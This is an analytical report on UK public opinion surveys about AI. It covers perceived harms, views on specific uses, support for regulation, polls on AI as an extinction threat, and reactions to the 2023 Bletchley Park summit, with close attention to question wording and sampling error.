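The survey used the same definition in August 2025 and June 2026, so those two rounds are the most comparable in the series. Between them, the share who disagreed that AI would benefit them rose by seven percentage points and the share who agreed fell by five. Random samples of this size would rarely differ by more than about two points by chance, or slightly more after weighting. The agency described agreement as broadly unchanged, which is true compared with 2023 but not with August 2025.

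In June 2026 it also asked how AI could affect people's own lives for the worse. The most common answers were:

- fake news or information that is hard to spot, 81%
- use of their personal data without permission, 77%
- a greater risk of falling victim to cybercrime, 63%

Nearly half of adults under 50 said that AI could put their job at risk, but few of the oldest did, presumably because most have retired. Of all adults, 41% thought AI could have no positive effect on their lives, while only 7% thought it could have no negative effect. The most commonly cited benefit was better access to learning or education, which only 29% mentioned.

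These figures show which harms people consider possible, though some of those people may think the harms unlikely. The August 2025 bulletin covered the use of AI by the government and in public transport and gave no results for a question of this kind, so there is no trend data on perceived harms yet.

### Frontier AI and loss of control

None of the reports on these surveys gives a figure for the risk of human extinction. The closest figure is the 34% who chose "humans losing control over AI" in PADAI's third wave. DSIT called this an existential risk and grouped it with cybercrime and terrorism, which very few people would expect to end humanity. DSIT suggested that warnings in the news before the survey had made such risks more familiar. Fieldwork began less than three months after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction.

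That result is hard to interpret. "Greatest" could mean the most likely risk or the most harmful one. Some people who feared losing control of AI may have used their three choices on other risks, and some who chose it may have been thinking of a faulty self-driving car. The result does show that the idea had reached the general public before the Bletchley Park summit, and that about as many people chose it as chose the loss of human creativity.

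For the fourth wave, DSIT added two options to the list of risks: the use of personal data without consent and AI's demand for energy. Its report gives no results for the question, so it doesn't show how many people saw AI as a threat to humanity. The omission is odd because the same report describes an analysis of posts on the social network X in which British news organisations often presented AI as such a threat, and some mentioned a "loss of control".

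The later surveys do not fill the gap. The six risks that DSIT highlighted from the Public Engagement Survey include nothing about control, and the survey's statement about making AI "safer" could cover anything from bad medical advice to catastrophe. The ONS question on harms is about people's own lives, so respondents are unlikely to think of a disaster that affects everybody.

The definition of AI shown to people in that survey lists ChatGPT alongside virtual assistants, music recommendations and phones that recognise their owner's face. It doesn't distinguish the most capable models from the rest, so an answer about "AI" may be mostly about products that nobody proposes to regulate as frontier AI.

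PADAI's question on government oversight has a similar problem. Respondents chose which areas governments should manage carefully so that AI does not lead to bad outcomes for users, and in 2024 the most common answers were healthcare (29%), the military (26%) and banking and finance (25%). A frontier model can be used in all three, but respondents could not answer that the government should regulate the company that built it.

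## What do Britons think of particular uses of AI?

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked Britons about specific uses of AI in November 2022 and again in November 2024. Asking this way separates a person's view of cancer screening from their view of driverless cars, which a single score for AI's effect on society, like the one in the government surveys, cannot do.

The first survey covered 17 uses of AI, from unlocking a phone with a face scan to autonomous weapons. The institutes asked each of the 4,010 respondents, all adults in Great Britain, about only nine uses, to keep the survey to about 20 minutes. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after fieldwork began, so Modhvadia presents the results as a record of opinion before interest in such tools surged.

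The second survey had 3,513 respondents across the UK and covered eight uses. Everyone answered questions about all eight, which provided more answers from small groups to analyse. According to Modhvadia, the survey recruited extra people from four groups, for totals of 433 Asian respondents, 198 Black respondents, 1,319 people on low incomes and 962 people with few digital skills. The institutes wanted at least 380 Black respondents, but NatCen's panel had only 353 Black members to invite.

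### Why the surveys name the uses

Most earlier research had asked about AI in general or about a single use, although Modhvadia notes that only 13% of people in the government's 2022 PADAI survey said they could explain AI fully. Opinions can also differ sharply between similar uses. In 2024 people were mostly positive about general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and mostly negative about mental health chatbots, even though the same technology can power both.

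Some of the difference between people's answers about cancer detection and welfare may come from how the survey described each use. Only 18% of people had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, so most respondents were reacting to a short description they had just read. In the 2022 descriptions, the AI for detecting cancer gave a prediction to a doctor, who stayed in charge, but officials would consider many welfare applications only after the computer had marked them as eligible.

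### The eight uses compared

For each use, people rated how beneficial they thought it would be and how concerned they were about it, both on four-point scales from "very" to "not at all". The analysts subtracted each person's concern from their perceived benefit to get a net score between −3 and +3. Someone who finds a use very beneficial and fairly concerning scores +1. A score of zero can mean that a person sees both great benefits and great dangers, or little of either.

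The table shows the 2024 results. The middle columns give the percentage who answered "very" or "fairly". A dash marks a figure that Modhvadia gives only in a chart.

| Use of AI | Had heard of it | Beneficial | Concerned | Average net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing cancer risk from a scan | – | 86 | – | +1.34 |
| Facial recognition in policing | 90 | 91 | 39 | +1.17 |
| General-purpose chatbots | 61 | 63 | 47 | +0.38 |
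| Assessing whether someone will repay a loan | 24 | – | – | positive |
| Robotic care assistants | 24 | 55 | 58 | −0.07 |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 18 | 47 | 59 | negative |
| Mental health chatbots | 25 | 36 | 63 | −0.56 |
| Driverless cars | 93 | 45 | 75 | negative |

Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, analysed the same survey by political values, which gives a rough idea of the missing scores. The most left-wing and most right-wing thirds of respondents both averaged −0.7 for driverless cars. The left-wing third averaged −0.1 for loans and −0.6 for welfare, while the right-wing third averaged 0.4 and 0.2, so the national figures for both uses are probably close to zero.

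Uses of AI do not seem to be more popular just because they are better known. Almost everyone had heard of driverless cars and police facial recognition, yet the two are near opposite ends of the table. For most uses, however, Modhvadia found that people who had heard of the technology were more positive about it than those who had not. The exceptions were police facial recognition and general-purpose chatbots.

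### Why people like some uses and not others

For each use, the institutes also showed people lists of possible benefits and concerns and let them tick as many as they liked. Speed was the most commonly chosen benefit for most uses, including some that people disliked overall. For example, half of respondents thought mental health chatbots would offer faster support.

People were about as likely to worry about relying too heavily on AI for popular uses as for unpopular ones. The share who worried was 64% for cancer detection, 60% for welfare and 57% for both loans and police facial recognition. Neither speed nor overreliance can therefore explain why people rate these uses so differently.

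Expectations of accuracy explain it better. The lists for seven of the eight uses let people tick that AI would be more accurate or effective than a human, and also that it would be less so:

| Use of AI | Better than a human | Worse than a human |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 66% | 13% |
| Cancer risk | 46% | 23% |
| Loan repayment | 30% | 25% |
| Robotic care assistants | 37% | 42% |
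| Driverless cars | 32% | 43% |
| Welfare eligibility | 23% | 35% |
| Mental health chatbots | 7% | 49% |

The three uses where more people expected AI to do better than a human had positive net scores, and the other four had negative ones. Seven uses are too few to prove that accuracy explains the scores. People may form an overall opinion first and then choose reasons that fit it. Sippy and colleagues think that a person's support for a use probably shapes how they judge its benefits and risks.

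**Cancer detection.** Respondents most often chose earlier diagnosis as a benefit (85%), and 64% expected fewer human errors. Half worried that it would be hard to know who was responsible for a mistake. Respondents liked the technology but still wanted a doctor to exercise judgement.

**Police facial recognition.** Nearly nine in ten respondents thought the technology would make it faster and easier to find wanted criminals and missing people. More than half ticked concerns about false accusations, overreliance or the sharing of personal information. These answers are poor evidence of opposition, because only 39% had said they were fairly or very concerned about the technology.

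The larger samples of ethnic minorities helped show differences in concern about police facial recognition, which was 57% among Black respondents, 52% among Asian respondents and 39% among the public as a whole. Only 198 respondents were Black, but the margin of error for that group is about seven points before weighting, far smaller than the 18-point gap between them and the public as a whole.

**Welfare assessment.** The most common worry, held by six in ten, was that AI would be less able than a welfare officer to take account of individual circumstances. 54% worried that its decisions would be hard to understand. Fewer people objected that AI would discriminate, though campaigners and officials have written a great deal about biased algorithms. 39% thought AI would be less likely than welfare officers to discriminate, while 14% thought it would be more likely to.

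Most people (63%) thought driverless cars would help those who have difficulty driving. But 69% thought the cars would not always work, and 66% said it would be hard to know who was to blame for a mistake. More people expected the cars to cause additional accidents (42%) than to prevent accidents (34%).

Later polls suggest that this distrust has lasted. In a YouGov poll of 1,000 British adults, 79% had little or no trust in driverless taxis and 59% would not feel comfortable riding in one under any circumstances. YouGov also polled Londoners online for the Greater London Authority's *Autonomous passenger vehicles June 2026* (2026) and found that 42% opposed introducing driverless taxis in the city and 29% supported it. Londoners' most common worry, at 48%, was how the cars would respond to emergencies and other unexpected situations.

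**Chatbots.** People valued general-purpose chatbots for automating repetitive tasks (56%) and learning (50%). Two-thirds feared users would lose their problem-solving or critical thinking skills. For mental health chatbots, the most common concerns were isolation from other people (68%), users not realising they were talking to a machine (63%) and harmful advice (62%).

The results for chatbots are probably more out of date than the rest. In late 2024, 40% of people had used a general-purpose chatbot for at least one of the tasks on the survey's list, and 7% had used a mental health chatbot. An Ipsos survey for the BBC put use of general-purpose chatbots at 58% in 2026, according to *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026).

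A survey of 2,002 UK adults in December 2025 found that 77% were enthusiastic about the benefits of chatbots and 70% were concerned about the risks. Both figures are well above the comparable ones from 2024, but neither increase is good evidence of a change in national opinion. The questions differed, and the respondents came from an opt-in panel, Prolific. Almost 60% of them had a degree.

Enock and Margetts also found that 31% of people who used chatbots at least weekly turned to them for personal and emotional support. Many people who would dislike the idea of a mental health chatbot may already use ChatGPT as one.

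### What changed between 2022 and 2024

Six of the eight uses were in both surveys, and the average net score fell for all of them:

| Use of AI | Net score, 2022 | Net score, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer risk | +1.58 | +1.34 |
| Facial recognition in policing | +1.23 | +1.17 |
| Loan repayment | positive | positive, but lower |
| Robotic care assistants | positive | −0.07 |
| Welfare eligibility | evenly balanced | negative |
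| Driverless cars | negative | more negative |

The fall for police facial recognition is small enough to be due to chance. Modhvadia describes the 2022 welfare score as positive in one part of the 2025 report and negative in another, but the original report found benefits and concerns evenly balanced.

People saw about as much benefit in these uses as before. The share who thought AI was beneficial for cancer detection fell from 88% to 86%, and for police facial recognition it rose from 86% to 91%. The scores fell because people had become more worried. Concern rose most for welfare assessment, from 44% to 59%.

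Concern about driverless cars rose only from 72% to 75%. About half of the 2022 sample answered that question, so chance could easily account for a difference of up to roughly 2.4 points, or somewhat more after weighting. The rise is therefore borderline, and published accounts differ on whether to count it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports increases for all six uses, while NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports increases for five, excluding driverless cars.

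Another reason for caution is that the share who had heard of AI for assessing loans fell from 35% to 24%, and the share who had heard of robotic care assistants fell from 32% to 24%. The most likely explanation, as with the similar fall in PADAI's early waves, is that the samples differed. The institutes drew the first sample from a panel run by the research company Kantar and the second from NatCen's panel. Modhvadia says comparisons between the surveys indicate trends but are not conclusive.

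Even so, the rise in concern about welfare assessment is probably at least partly real. It is larger than the unexplained falls in awareness, and respondents who were simply more hostile to AI should also have seen less benefit in it.

### Experience of harm

The 2024 survey asked people about four harms they might have come across online and that AI might have generated:

- false information, which 61% had encountered
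- financial fraud or scams, 58%
- deepfakes, meaning fabricated images or videos of real people, 58%
- content promoting violence, abuse or hate, 39%

Two-thirds (67%) said they had encountered at least one of these harms at least a few times, and 39% said they had done so many times. The Ada Lovelace Institute's description of this as widespread exposure to harms from AI goes further than the answers allow. For each harm, at least 20% of people were unsure whether AI had produced what they saw. Others may have been wrong, since a human can write a scam email and a good deepfake may fool everyone who watches it. Encountering a harm is also different from suffering one, and the figures count both people who see an obvious deepfake of a politician and people whose own faces appear in one.

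People aged 18 to 24 reported the most exposure, with 85% having come across deepfakes and 81% false information. The survey included only 73 people of that age.

Almost everyone (94%) was very or somewhat concerned about the spread of such content. People already encounter these harms on their phones, and the figure does not measure how many fear a catastrophe.

### Responsibility, powers and explanations

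When the second survey asked who should be most responsible for ensuring that AI is used safely, 58% chose an independent regulator and 58% chose the companies developing it. These are separate figures, so the share who chose both could be as low as 16%, although Modhvadia summarises the result as 58% wanting both to be responsible. People over 55 were more likely to choose a regulator than the companies, while those under 45 preferred the companies.

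An independent regulator was also the most popular choice in 2022, with 41%. People could choose at most two options in that survey, which lowered all the figures, so the 17-point difference does not show that support for a regulator rose by that much.

The institutes then asked how important it was for the government or independent regulators, and not only private companies, to have powers to stop the use of a harmful product, monitor risks, set safety standards and obtain safety information from developers. More than 75% thought it very important for public bodies to have such powers, and 88% thought the power to stop a product was important.

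The result on stopping a product is of limited use for designing a law. Modhvadia describes the power in one place as applying if a product causes harm, and in another as applying if somebody judges that it poses a risk of serious harm. Under the first description, a regulator might have to wait until people had been harmed, whereas under the second it could act earlier. The question also didn't mention any drawbacks of stopping a product.

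A separate question included a trade-off, in which AI can make faster and more accurate decisions than a human but nobody may be able to explain them. Only 8% thought accuracy was more important than an explanation, compared with 10% in 2022. The most popular answer, at 37%, was that humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them. That option let people avoid choosing between accuracy and explainability, but the share who put accuracy first is still notably small, given how much people's opinions of individual uses seem to depend on accuracy.

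Most people (63%) were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives. Half felt that current decisions about AI did not represent their views and values, while 27% felt they did.

### Would laws make people more comfortable?

The most widely quoted result comes from a question in both surveys about what, if anything, "would make you more comfortable with AI technologies being used". People could tick as many answers as they liked. The most popular answer was laws and regulations that prohibit certain uses and guide the use of all AI. The share who ticked it rose from 62% in 2022 to 72% in 2024.

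Sampling error cannot explain the rise. Everyone in both surveys answered the question, so the margin of error for the difference is:

1.96 × √( 0.62 × 0.38 / 4,010 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 3,513 ) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

Even if weighting halved the effective size of both samples, the margin would be only 3 points.

The change from a British to a UK sample does not explain the rise either. The second survey had 156 respondents in Northern Ireland, just over 4% of the total before weighting. If opinion in Great Britain had stayed at 62% and all 156 had ticked the answer about laws, the UK figure would still have been below 64%.

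A more serious possibility is that people in the second survey ticked more boxes overall. They chose many of the benefits, as well as many of the concerns, more often. The share who thought facial recognition would help the police find people faster rose from 77% to 89%, and the share who expected AI to reduce human error in cancer detection rose from 53% to 64%. It would be odd for the public to have become both more worried about AI and keener on its advantages. The list of things that might make people more comfortable had also grown from seven options to eight.

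This tendency cannot explain everything, because some answers did not become more popular. The share worried about false accusations from facial recognition, for example, was 54% both times. On the question about comfort, the share who ticked procedures for appealing to a human rose six points, from 59% to 65%, which was four points less than the increase for laws. Demand for legal safeguards probably grew, but perhaps by less than ten points.

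The question was about what would reassure people, not what the government should do, so the share who want a law could be higher or lower than 72%. Someone might feel more comfortable with a law in place but oppose it because it would slow down medical research. Someone else might want a strict law but not tick the box because they expect companies to ignore it. A third person might not tick it because they are already comfortable with AI.

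The answer option about laws also combines a ban on certain uses with rules for all uses. It does not mention frontier AI or a new act of Parliament. A respondent who chose it could have been thinking of a ban on police facial recognition or of existing data protection law.

Published summaries have often blurred this distinction. NatCen's website reported that 72% "support laws regulating AI use", although its press release on the same data correctly said that such laws would make people feel more comfortable. The Ada Lovelace Institute described the result accurately in its headline, but then quoted its associate director, Octavia Field Reid, saying that the government's failure to legislate was in direct contrast to a growing desire for regulation. The institute's separate 2025 polling on regulators is better evidence for that claim because it asked about regulation itself.

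## How many Britons think AI could end humanity?

British polls since 2023 give figures from 9% to 75%, mostly because pollsters asked different kinds of questions. Some asked people what might cause human extinction and counted how many named AI. Others asked people directly how worried they were about AI. Pollsters have less often asked whether people expect humanity to die out, or when.

### Choosing from a list of dangers

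YouGov has the longest British series of polls on this question. It shows people a list of dangers, asks which, if any, are "the most likely to cause human extinction", and tells them to "select up to three". The list in YouGov (2022) had ten named dangers, including the bees dying out and an alien invasion. The list put AI and robots in a single entry, so some of the people who chose that entry may have been thinking of killer robots from films.

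The table shows the percentage who chose four of the dangers. A dash means that the published accounts give no exact figure.

| | 2016 | January 2022 | After the invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | May–June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 38 | 43 | 61 | 55 |
| Climate change | 31 | 42 | 41 | 38 |
| A pandemic | 27 | 30 | – | 29 |
| Robots or AI | 5 | 7 | 7 | 17 |

The January 2022 survey had 1,747 respondents and the 2023 survey had 2,076, all adults in Great Britain. With samples of that size, chance could explain a difference of about two points, or slightly more after weighting, so the ten-point rise for AI was real. YouGov (2023) pointed out that AI was also the only danger on the list that more people chose in 2023 than after the invasion.

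The poll's timing probably raised the 17% figure, which may have been a temporary peak. Fieldwork began on 31 May 2023, according to *Likelihood of various human extinction events and the need for government contingency plans* (Field, 2023), an entry in a catalogue of polls that touch on religion. The day before, the heads of the leading AI companies had signed the statement that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and respondents then saw the same three dangers on YouGov's list.

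YouGov asked about the causes of extinction again on 20 and 21 January 2025, with a sample of 2,225 (Field, 2025, *Likelihood of various human extinction events*). In *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, Christine Shawcroft, vice chair of the anti-nuclear campaign group London CND, wrote that two-thirds of people chose nuclear war. She didn't mention the share who chose AI, so her account doesn't show whether the 2023 increase lasted.

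Because the question allows up to three choices, it measures how AI ranks against other dangers. If a war led more people to choose nuclear weapons, the figure for AI could fall even if nobody feared AI less. But the limit is not the main reason so few people chose AI, because many left it out when they had a choice to spare. In January 2022, 86% of people chose at least one cause, and the percentages for all the causes added up to 203, so those people made about 2.4 choices each.

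People can name a likely cause of human extinction without expecting it to happen. In the same survey, 23% said humans would never die out, but only 14% answered "don't know" when YouGov asked for the most likely causes. At least 9% of the sample must therefore have named a cause for something they thought would never happen, so it would be a mistake to report them as expecting extinction.

YouGov also asked whether the government should be "developing realistic contingency plans" for each danger. Support for planning against robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 43% in January 2022 and 64% in 2023. In 2023, support was similar for volcanoes and tsunamis (64%) and meteorites (62%), but above 80% for climate change, pandemics and nuclear war.

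Many more people choose AI on this question because they don't have to weigh it against nuclear war for a place in their top three. People also readily support contingency plans. In January 2022, 15% wanted one for an alien invasion, although only 2% had picked aliens as a likely cause of extinction.

### Naming dangers without a list

Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises charities and their funders, used an open question instead of a list. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024 it surveyed 1,452 adults in Great Britain through the Prolific panel. It gave them three empty boxes to name the things they thought "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". An AI model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked the categories by hand.

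After weighting, 75% of people named war or weapons of mass destruction in some form. The figures for narrower categories included:

- climate change, 58%
- nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 42%
- pandemics, 37%
- asteroids, solar flares and other cosmic events, 25%
- natural disasters, 10%
- AI or robots, 9%

Rethink Priorities counted answers about technology in general separately, so the 9% excludes people who wrote only "technology", even if they meant AI. The figure is close to results from abroad. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, had asked a similar open question in the United States and the Netherlands, where about 7% and 11% of people mentioned AI.

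The dangers ranked in much the same order as in YouGov's poll, except that climate change overtook nuclear weapons. Almost everyone filled in all three boxes in the open survey, while YouGov's respondents chose about two dangers on average, so each danger should have scored higher in the open survey. Climate change scored 58%, against 38% in YouGov's 2023 poll, but AI scored 9%, against 17%. AI made up roughly 8% of all answers when respondents chose from a list and 3% when they had no list.

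Rethink Priorities offered two explanations and called both speculative. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, until they see it on a list and realize it is an acceptable answer.

A third possibility is that worry had subsided. Fourteen months separated the two surveys, and the earlier one took place in a week of alarming headlines. The respondents also came from different panels. The comparison suggests that a list raises the figure for AI, but it can't show by how much.

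The open question also has a weakness, because respondents had three boxes to fill even if they thought extinction in the next century was absurd. The 9% who named AI as one of their three answers could therefore think the danger is large or tiny.

Another 2023 YouGov survey asked for people's first thoughts about AI rather than about extinction. Only 17% said they thought first of its apocalyptic potential, while 52% thought first of everyday matters such as its effect on jobs and society. (This figure is unrelated to the 17% who chose AI from the list of causes.) In 2026, YouGov had an AI system interview volunteers, and 32% of them brought up fraud, deepfakes and other misuse. Evidently, most people do not immediately connect AI with extinction, whichever of the two they are asked about.

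### Worry about AI as a threat to humanity

The highest British figure comes from YouGov's online poll of 1,287 UK adults on 4 December 2025, in which 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. That includes 29% who were very concerned and 45% who were somewhat concerned (the sum differs because of rounding). Another 20% were not very concerned or not concerned at all.

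YouGov's article paraphrases the question and does not quote it, which matters because small differences in wording could be important here. If the paraphrase is close, several things about the question made it easy to express concern:

- It named AI, so nobody had to think of the danger for themselves.
- It did not ask people to compare AI with any other danger.
- It concerned something that "could" happen "eventually", which almost nobody can rule out.
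- A "threat to humanity" need not mean extinction. Mass unemployment, a war fought by machines or a public that can no longer tell truth from lies might all qualify.

Questions about concern are also ambiguous. Some people may take into account how unlikely the event seems, while others report only how terrible it would be. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand could reasonably be "somewhat concerned", given what is at stake. The 29% who were very concerned are a better guide to how many people are seriously worried.

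In a 2023 YouGov poll of 20,810 US adults, 46% were concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", including 19% who were very concerned. That is far below the British 75%, but the more specific wording may explain only part of the gap, because the two polls were more than two years apart and in different countries.

In a follow-up poll, YouGov found at least four other possible causes of extinction that concerned more Americans than AI did. It also noted that people express more concern about a named cause than about extinction in general. This is illogical, because extinction in general includes extinction from any named cause, but a named cause is easier to picture. This effect matters when interpreting the British figure of 75%, because YouGov's article gives no equivalent figure for nuclear war or climate change.

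*UK Compass*, a report by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, compares how concerned people were about a range of harms from AI with how likely they thought each one was. It uses a survey that YouGov carried out in December 2025 with a weighted sample of 2,774 UK adults.

People rated loss of privacy, the replacement of low-paid jobs and the manipulation of financial markets high for both concern and likelihood. They were also very concerned about bioweapons and AI's involvement in controlling nuclear weapons, but thought them less likely. These two risks are the closest on the list to a catastrophe that could kill millions, although neither is the same as extinction. If people regard extinction in a similar way, many of the 75% worry about it without expecting it to happen.

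### Whether people expect extinction, and when

In its daily question of 10 September 2026, YouGov asked Britons whether the possibility of AI "ending all human life" was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". This came closer to measuring belief than the December 2025 question, because it can only be about extinction and doesn't ask about feelings. But "realistic" can mean either that the event will probably happen or only that it could, so the share of people who choose it doesn't show how likely they think extinction is. YouGov asked the question during a month of public warnings about AI, and reported that same month in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* that general worry was growing.

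The older YouGov surveys did ask about time, though for extinction from any cause. In January 2022, people answered as follows when asked how many years it would take "for humans to die out":

| Time until humans die out | Share |
|---|---|
| Less than 100 years | 3% |
| 101 to 500 years | 12% |
| 501 to 1,000 years | 10% |
| More than 1,000 years | 24% |
| Never | 23% |
| Don't know | 27% |

People were a little more optimistic in 2016, when YouGov found that 30% thought humanity would never die out and 10% expected it to die out within 500 years. In both years hardly anybody expected extinction within a century.

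YouGov also asked in January 2022 how likely it was that "a human extinction event will strike in your lifetime". Only 9% thought it likely, while 57% thought it very unlikely. When YouGov repeated the question in 2023, no more than 11% thought it likely, although the share who chose AI as a likely cause had more than doubled. The warnings that spring seem to have changed which dangers people took seriously without making them think extinction in their lifetime was much more likely.

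Anyone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone in their lifetime should also think an extinction event is likely in their lifetime, so if people answered consistently, at most 11% could have held that view of AI in 2023. A survey that asked about AI directly might well find a higher share, because naming a cause makes extinction seem more plausible. Both surveys also came long before the AI models of 2026.

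None of these questions asked Britons for a probability. Rethink Priorities did ask Americans for one, and a single number can't summarise their answers well. The most common estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. Quoting only the first figure would suggest that the typical American thinks the risk negligible, even though half of respondents put it at about 15% or higher. Few people have much practice estimating the chance of remote events, and some probably pick a middling number because they have no idea.

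### Why 9% and 75% can both be right

Each format measures something different:

| What the question measures | What people had to do | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First thoughts about extinction | Write down three causes | July–August 2024 | 9% named AI |
| Rank among dangers | Choose up to three causes from a list | May–June 2023 | 17% chose AI |
| Support for precautions | Say whether the government should plan for the threat | May–June 2023 | 64% said yes for AI |
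| Worry when prompted | Say how concerned they were about AI as a threat to humanity | December 2025 | 75% were concerned |
| Expectation of extinction from any cause | Say how likely it was in their lifetime | January 2022 | 9% said likely |

The same person can count towards the 75% and the 64% but not the 9% or the 17% without contradicting herself. A woman might think nuclear war is the greatest danger to humanity, followed by climate change, a pandemic and then AI. In the Rethink Priorities survey, she fills her three boxes with the first three, and she does not choose AI from YouGov's list. If YouGov asks whether she is concerned that AI could threaten humanity, she answers "somewhat", because what she has read about it worries her. She wants the government to have a plan, but she thinks it very unlikely that humans will die out in her lifetime.

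The surveys had different respondents, so nobody knows how many people are like her, but the gap between 9% and 75% means there could be a great many. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, since the margins of error before weighting are about 1.5 points for the first figure and 2.4 for the second. It is also unlikely that 66% of the country became worried in the 16 months between the two surveys. Plotting the two figures on one graph would therefore make a difference in the questions look like a change in opinion.

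The best evidence for the effect of question format comes from an April 2023 Rethink Priorities poll that asked 2,444 American adults several versions of the question. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, but 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause it within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. Because the same people answered every version in one survey, the differences must come from what each question asked.

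A campaign group that wants to show public alarm will quote the 75%, and a sceptic will quote the 9%. Both figures are accurate if quoted with the question asked. But it is false to say that "three-quarters of Britons think AI will wipe out humanity" or that "only 9% of Britons are worried about AI wiping out humanity".

### Do people have a settled view?

All these polls face a more basic objection. Human extinction is so remote from daily life that most people may have no opinion about it until a pollster asks, and may then make one up on the spot. If so, the results depend more on how the questionnaire is written than on what the public already thought.

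The January 2022 survey somewhat supports the objection. In it, 9% of people thought extinction likely in their lifetime, but only 3% expected it within a century (11% and 4% among those aged 25 to 49). The first share should be no larger than the second, because hardly any adult will live for another 100 years. Some of the difference may come from people who answered "don't know" about the number of years, and others may have taken an "extinction event" to mean a disaster that leaves survivors. Even so, respondents do not seem to have thought about the matter beforehand.

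Vaguer wording produces even higher figures. Christian Today's *One in four Brits expect an apocalyptic disaster in their lifetime* reports an older YouGov poll in which 23% thought such a disaster likely. The polls were years apart, but most of the difference from 9% is probably because "apocalyptic disaster" covers much more than the death of every human.

People who say they expect extinction often treat it as a minor issue, which is another sign of shallow opinion. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Some of them may think nothing can be done, or that it will not happen for centuries. Others may have agreed to a dramatic idea without really believing it.

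The objection is a good reason to distrust the level of any one figure, but a weaker reason to distrust changes over time. If people answered at random, repeating a question in the same words would produce either the same result or meaningless variation. Instead, the results have changed in response to events. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the share who chose nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction rose by 18 points within weeks, while YouGov found every other cause effectively unchanged. In 2023, only the share choosing AI rose. People may not have had a considered estimate of either danger, but they had noticed events and changed their answers about the relevant danger.

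American results also suggest that people are not answering at random, because their answers have divided by political outlook. YouGov has asked Americans since 2023 whether they are concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42% to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

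The change in opinion on nuclear war mostly outlasted the headlines, which suggests that people were not only repeating the news. The figure slipped from 61% to 55% by mid-2023, but had risen to about two-thirds by January 2025, almost three years after the invasion. To test whether the same is true of AI, pollsters would need to repeat a question with the same wording, well away from a burst of publicity. The December 2025 poll can't yet be used for this because YouGov reported no earlier result for that question. The 75% figure could begin a new series if YouGov asks the question again.

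## Did the public notice the Bletchley Park summit?

No pollster appears to have published a figure for how many Britons had heard of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It was in the news, but in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, a commentary for the Institute for Government think tank, Gill (2023) made an informed guess that voters were unlikely to notice it much. Polls from that autumn show what people thought of the summit once a pollster had mentioned it, and later surveys give some idea of whether it changed anyone's mind about AI.

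### Who came and what they agreed

The guest list included delegates from 27 countries, 40 technology industry organisations and 46 academic and civil society organisations. The US vice president, Kamala Harris, came, as did the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Elon Musk also came, and Sunak interviewed him afterwards for Musk's social network, X.

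The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration acknowledged the risk of catastrophe and agreed to work together to identify AI's risks. The declaration put no legal duties on companies. Sunak also announced that AI companies would give governments early access to their models, though Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, found the details light. The summit also led to a scientific report on the risks, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and plans for further summits in South Korea and France. Sunak said the agreements would "tip the balance in favor of humanity" (Kinnard, 2023, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*).

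The summit focused on frontier AI from the start. The UK Government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*, which announced the venue, gave the aim as rapid international action on frontier AI safety. Ministers argued that AI was developing at unprecedented speed because of greater computing power and better model design, and that the country had to tackle the risks to get the benefits (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Regulators already dealt with AI in fields such as medicine and finance, but nobody regulated the underlying models.

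The subject also suited Sunak politically. A week before the summit he said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and he wanted AI companies to open offices in the country. An international meeting about future dangers let him take the risks seriously without proposing a law.

### What people thought of the idea

In the most useful poll, Savanta surveyed 2,060 people across the UK for the political news site PoliticsHome. According to PoliticsHome's *Public Supports AI Safety Summit But Thinks Big Tech Has Too Much*, 76% thought it important for the UK to host the summit and 15% did not. The 76% had not necessarily heard of the summit before the poll. People can easily call an event important when they have just learned of it from the question, and hosting it seemed to have no downside for them.

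The main political row before the summit was over China's invitation. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) describes how Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to ask him to reconsider it. The public seems to have agreed with Sunak, since 73% told Savanta it was important for China to attend and only 14% said it was not.

But respondents said much the same about every country on the list. The figure was 78% for the United States and 63% for Brazil, the lowest of the seven, even though Brazil's inclusion was not controversial. Many people probably thought a global summit should include all the large economies. The published account of the question includes none of the objections to China, so support might have been lower if respondents had heard them.

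Pollsters do not seem to have asked whether the summit would achieve anything. Confidence in the government was low, which does not suggest high hopes. In the Savanta poll, 38% trusted the government to develop policies that would reduce the risks of AI, and 51% did not. On 26 October, the day of Sunak's main speech on AI, YouGov (2023) asked 2,805 adults in Great Britain how confident they were that current and future governments could regulate it effectively, and only about one in seven were confident. However, a person could doubt ministers' ability to regulate AI and still expect the summit to produce a useful agreement on testing.

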